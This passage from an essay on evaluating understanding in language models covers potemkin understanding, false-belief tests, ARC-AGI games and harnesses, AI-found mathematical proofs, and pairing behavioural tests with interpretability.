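A few good questions are usually enough to show whether a pupil knows what a haiku is. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will catch the mistake.

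"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that classifies each relevant piece of text as a valid or invalid use of the concept. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A set of questions is a "keystone" if no person could answer them all correctly without having the correct interpretation, and if removing any question would make that possible. Suppose that people misunderstand haiku in just two ways. Some think that any three short lines will do, and others think that every line has five syllables. The first group would wrongly accept a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku, and the second would wrongly reject a 5-7-5 poem, so asking whether each of these poems is a haiku gives a keystone of two questions.

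A model might misunderstand a concept in a way no person does. For example, it might accept 5-7-5 poems as haiku unless they mention a city, and it would still pass if neither test poem mentions one. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the villages of painted façades. They conclude that keystones are valid for models if models can misinterpret a concept in exactly the ways people can. It would be enough, though, if every way a model can misinterpret the concept were also a way people do.

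Exams test human understanding less well than the argument implies, since students do pass by cramming. But the argument explains why GPT-4's bar exam result was so hard to interpret. Examiners designed the exam to catch the mistakes law graduates make, and nobody had a list of the mistakes a language model might make.

### The transparent bag

Psychologists test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs by telling them a story in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where the character will look for it. Children start to get this right between the ages of four and six. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which GPT-4 did as well as people on such false-belief tasks, and better on tests of irony and other non-literal language.

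Critics pointed out that the published tests had probably been in GPT-4's training data, so other researchers wrote new ones. For Kosinski's study, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. On another new set of tests, it scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. So memorization didn't explain all of its success, though it may well have explained part of it.

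Tomer Ullman altered the familiar tasks instead. In one original task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often still answered that she would believe it contained chocolate. A model that had learned the usual pattern of these stories would make this mistake.

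Pi and colleagues offer another explanation for the errors models made on Ullman's tasks, tracing many of them to missing knowledge about the world. A model that has only read about transparent bags may not infer that a person holding one can see what is in it. When the researchers spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared. Those errors are better evidence of what the model didn't know about bags than of an inability to track beliefs, so failed tests need as much interpretation as passed ones.

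GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, and their scores don't indicate what current models can do. The method of changing one detail that should change the answer is still useful, but, as Pi and colleagues showed, researchers must also check what else the change requires of the model.

### Defining a haiku and recognising one

When a person defines a concept correctly, that is good evidence that they understand it, so Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use the concepts they defined. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. To avoid testing the models on poems they had seen in training, they took some of the poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended.

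The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Failure rate after a correct definition |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 |
| Produce an example | 0.40 |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 |

The top figure is double the models' actual error rate, which was about 27%. The researchers doubled it because a model could get half of these questions right by guessing, and they wanted pure guessing to score 1. Requiring a few correct applications as well as a definition improved the keystone only modestly.

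GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote a verse that didn't fit it, and then acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme. Explaining something is only one of the abilities Hills lists as part of understanding it, and here GPT-4o showed that ability without the others.

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human who understood the concepts would answer like this. This is the weakest part of the paper, because they support it with selected examples and did not give the whole test to a group of people. Plenty of students can define the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it) and fail to spot it in a stranger's account of a quarrel, which is roughly what the psychology questions required. The rhyme questions raise a different doubt, because rhyme depends on sound, and a model trained on text has to work out pronunciation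 from spelling and from what people have written about it. Some of the failures may resemble the one with the transparent bag.

The researchers also asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so its answers often conflicted. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.04. Yet R1 was no better than the rest at applying concepts, and it tied for the worst score on the editing task. The paper attributes the failures to incoherence, but R1's look more like a consistent misunderstanding or a lack of skill.

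In a last experiment, models wrote new questions on a subject, answered them and then marked the answers. One model wrote a question about how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then marked the answer wrong. The models' marks differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such difference as a misunderstanding in either the answer or the marking. But someone who knows what a third cousin is can still lose count of the generations in a family tree.

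### Games that come without rules

Another way to avoid contamination is to set problems that nobody has seen. François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests do this with coloured grids. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time. A system scores 100% if it does at least as well as they did on every level.

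The best models scored 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the December scores for newer models.

| Model | Score when it keeps only its own notes | Score when it keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
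| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves the reasoning behind the model's earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. The low scores had come partly from discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

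A harness can supply a method as well as memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights. This is good evidence that these models can carry out the method, but weaker evidence that they would have thought of it themselves, because the harness's designers chose it.

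ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra did something similar in its notes, turning unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and inventing a shorthand for keeping track of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, was delighted. But he adds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that we don't know how robust this ability is, or much about how the system works.

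### One test, several kinds of solver

The grid puzzles also show that a test may reveal little about mechanism. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses a puzzle's examples, and people can read every step of its reasoning. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version of the test, about the same share as the leading entries in the 2025 competition had solved of the private puzzles.

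Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, instead trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half. The model was trained only on the puzzles, including the worked examples from those it would be tested on, and saw no English text. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde notes that although each puzzle has its own rule, the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles.

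The top-ranked systems in 2026 are elaborate. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, several copies of an open language model write and test programs, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For the games, each copy tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so whatever a copy learns about a game is in its files and the text it is working from.

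This is hard to call retrieval, because a system that guesses a rule, tests it, crosses it out and tries another is doing much of what we mean by working something out. But a claim about understanding has to be about the model together with its files and tools, because the model would lose track of the game without them. Someone who holds the ability view can easily accept this. On the inner-organisation view, we also need to know whether the rules in the files guide the play, and we can't tell that from the score alone.

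### A proof nobody had written

Mathematics offers problems that are new in a stronger sense, since until recently nobody knew the answers. On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which dates from the 1980s. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, then

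6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

A mathematical object called the class group measures how badly it fails. Some members of this group, always including the neutral element, give the neutral element when five copies are combined. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), the new theorem is that the average number of such members, over all systems built from the square root of a negative number, is exactly 2.

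Mathematicians had settled the matching question for three in 1971, but for five they could not even show that the average was finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese account, describes how a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 solved the problem for five in stages. The agents lowered the best known bound almost to the right size, then showed that the average was finite, then that it was more than 1, and finally that it was 2.

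One of their ideas is short enough to follow. Writing the group's operation as addition, the members in question are those for which 5x = 0. The agents introduced a second member y and used two smaller conditions:

2x = y and 2y = −x

Substituting the first condition into the second gives 4x = −x, which is 5x = 0 again. The pair of conditions is easier to handle because it makes the problem resemble the one about three that mathematicians had already solved. The agents then had to control many error terms, using tools from ergodic theory, a different part of mathematics. The proof checker Lean verified the main theorems.

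The model could not have recalled this proof, because there was none to remember. A model that had learned only which words tend to occur in number theory papers would not write 191 pages that a proof checker accepts. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, also proved the Riemann hypothesis. Results like these are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models merely repeat their training text.

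### What a proof leaves open

A proof can be new even if its methods are old. In October 2026, after OpenAI had published solutions to more than a hundred open problems, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, in the solutions to two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Sauer was stunned and called the solutions deeply creative. They could also be described as recombining known techniques, but Sauer says that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them again and again, so if recombination ruled out understanding, it would rule it out for most mathematicians too.

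It is harder to say how the agents found the right combination. Suppose that a proof has 100 steps and that a system has a one in ten chance of guessing each. If it could check only the finished proof, it would need about

10¹⁰⁰ attempts

on average. If it could check each step before going on to the next, it would need about

100 × 10 = 1,000 attempts

A fairly weak guesser can achieve a lot with a good checker. DeepMind organised its system to take advantage of this. Several agents worked on a proof in parallel, while others reviewed the drafts and treated every step as wrong until it was shown to be right. When a draft failed, the system permanently recorded any parts that had passed review, along with the approaches that had not worked.

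This doesn't reduce the achievement to luck. Lean was used only after the written proof was finished, so during the search the reviewers had to recognise valid steps themselves, and something had to pick out the steps worth trying from the endless number that are valid but useless. But the proof is direct evidence only about the whole team of agents, and indirect evidence about the model they run on. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) gave "superficial understanding and hallucinations" in advanced subjects as a reason for building an agent with its own verifier. Better models and better organisation may both have contributed since then, and we can't tell from the theorem how much each did.

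The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents, and the researchers pressed them to go beyond a finite average and find the exact one. According to 新智元, however, Pagano grasped the main idea only after the agents had completed their proof. He then generalised the idea from five to any odd prime and gave it back to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to prove further results.

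Pagano's generalisation meets Woodward's criterion because it shows what would have happened if the number had been different. It is very good evidence that Pagano understood the proof. The agents' later results are also good evidence about their understanding, though they were working from a framework they had been given. It would be worth knowing whether they could have found the general version without help.

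### Explaining it on video

A person can now have a correct proof without understanding it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for this reason. Its 2027 programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work.

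The rule relies mainly on an explanation, which is reasonable because people have to give it. An author who doesn't follow the argument will usually be vague about the hard step, though a determined one could memorize a script. The same test would tell us far less about a model. By 2025, models could define concepts well while misapplying them, and Claude could explain a method of addition that it had not used. Questions that nobody could have prepared for would be a better test of both authors and models. For example, an examiner could ask what goes wrong in the Cohen–Lenstra proof if five is replaced by nine, or which step fails first if an assumption is removed.

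### Comparing models with people

The same test conditions can affect a model and a person very differently. A person playing one of the ARC games remembers the previous level without being told to take notes, while a model under the standard harness remembers only what it wrote down. ARC Prize has a good reason to use that harness, which is to compare companies' models on equal terms. For comparing models with people, the version that keeps the model's reasoning seems closer to human memory.

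Allowing for such differences can go too far, so an examiner has to decide what she is testing before she decides what help to give. If she is testing whether a model can track beliefs, it is fair to tell it that someone can see through a transparent bag, because people already know this. But that help is unfair if she is testing whether the model understands everyday situations, since recognizing that the bag's transparency matters is part of the task.

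Whatever help the tester gives the model, people should take the test too. ARC Prize tested people who had never seen the games. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people, so we can't tell from their results how unusual the models' mistakes were. The choice of people also matters. GPT-4 did well compared with six-year-olds but less well compared with adults. For a system that proves an open conjecture in number theory, hardly anyone could serve as a comparison.

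A fair comparison would also report how much the person and the model had practised. Someone new to grid puzzles may solve one in a minute, while a model may have trained on thousands of similar ones. On the ability view, this difference in practice does not matter if both would do equally well on every further puzzle. But it affects how confident we can be that they would, because the person has shown that she can solve an unfamiliar kind of puzzle and the model may not have.

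### Using tests and inspection together

Tests and inspection can make up for each other's weaknesses. A test covers only a few of the possible questions, and inspection can suggest others to try. If researchers find a circuit that favours the longest answer, they can write questions where the longest answer is wrong. Inspection can make a model look better than it is, as it did with two of the taxi models until tests with forced detours revealed their flaws.

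The define-then-apply test, which asks a model to define a concept and then use it, would be a good way to combine behavioural and internal evidence. In an open model, researchers could look for features that are active when it defines a haiku and check whether the same features are active when it judges one. They could then suppress those features. If the model lost both abilities, one mechanism would probably be serving both. If it lost only one, we would know that a good definition was poor evidence that the model could recognise a haiku. Researchers could draw either conclusion without assuming that models misunderstand things as people do.

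Frieder's game-playing system allows a simpler experiment because it writes its rules in files. A researcher could change a confirmed rule, so that a red square opened a door instead of closing it, and watch what the system did next. If it planned its moves around the false rule and then corrected the file when the door stayed shut, it would be using the rule to choose its moves and revising the rule based on what happened in the game. If its moves stayed the same, the file would be describing its decisions without influencing them. The system's language model is open, so researchers could also look for the rule in its activations.

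Outside researchers can't do this with GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 unless the companies give them access. Otherwise they have to rely on performance, and Chen and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim until it matches the evidence. The ARC results support the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its earlier reasoning preserved, can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games as efficiently as people can. They don't yet support the same claim about the model without that memory, or about situations much messier than a grid of coloured squares.
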